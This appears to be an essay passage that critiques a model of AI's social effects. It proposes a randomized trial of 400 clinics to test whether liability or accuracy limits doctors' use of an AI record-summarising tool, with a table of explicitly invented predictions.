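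The central claim is that AI changes society mainly by helping some people and organisations pursue their goals more effectively than others. On this view, AI could transform competition between law firms without visibly changing national output. Researchers can also check each step from adoption to power. For example, if large firms adopt the product but win no more clients, their advantage has not turned into power.

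The order of the links is less convincing. Regulation and structural constraints come last, but payment rules held back telehealth before most clinics had adopted it, and the wish to please a regulator can affect a product's design. The model also allows a technology to have important local effects without large effects on society. That is reasonable, but anyone using the model has to name the local effect in advance, or finding nothing will never count against the theory.

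### A study that could fail

Researchers could measure how much liability discourages doctors from using AI by running a trial of a tool that summarises patients' records. They would randomly assign 400 clinics to four equal groups. Two groups would get the supplier's current model, and two would get a newer, more accurate one. For each model, one group would sign a standard contract that leaves clinics responsible for errors, and the other would sign a contract under which the supplier pays all compensation. Price and training would be the same for all clinics.

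The constraint is measurable because the clinic's share of any compensation is either 100% or zero. The researchers would publish their predictions by 1 February 2027 and start the trial on 1 March. They would use the software's logs, rather than doctors' memories, to calculate the share of patient records that doctors summarised with it in February 2028. Measuring use in the trial's twelfth month gives clinics time to adjust. The table shows invented predictions from three explanations of low use.

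| Group | If accuracy is the problem | If liability is the problem | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, clinic pays | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Current model, supplier pays | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| Newer model, clinic pays | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| Newer model, supplier pays | 35% | 35% | 40% |

To judge the effect of liability, the researchers would compare the 200 clinics under one contract with the 200 under the other. If clinics typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points, the confidence interval will extend about 5 points either side of the result. If the two groups differed by only 3 points, the interval would run from −2 to 8, which excludes both the 15 points that the liability explanation predicts and the 10 that the mixed one predicts. Researchers who had blamed liability would have to give up that claim, at least for this tool. A difference of 12 points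 would give an interval from 7 to 17 and rule out the explanation based on accuracy alone.

Clinics that volunteer for the trial are probably keener on AI than average, so the researchers should record how many refuse to take part and why. The supplier's promise covers compensation but not a doctor's reputation, and some doctors may not trust the promise until a court has tested it. The results would apply only to two models from 2027, although comparing them would give some idea of whether liability matters less as accuracy improves.

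The researchers should also have independent doctors check a sample of the summaries for mistakes that the clinics missed. If clinics that don't have to pay for errors use the tool more but check its work less, liability is both slowing uptake and protecting patients. A health ministry could then weigh the extra use against the extra mistakes before deciding whether to change the law.
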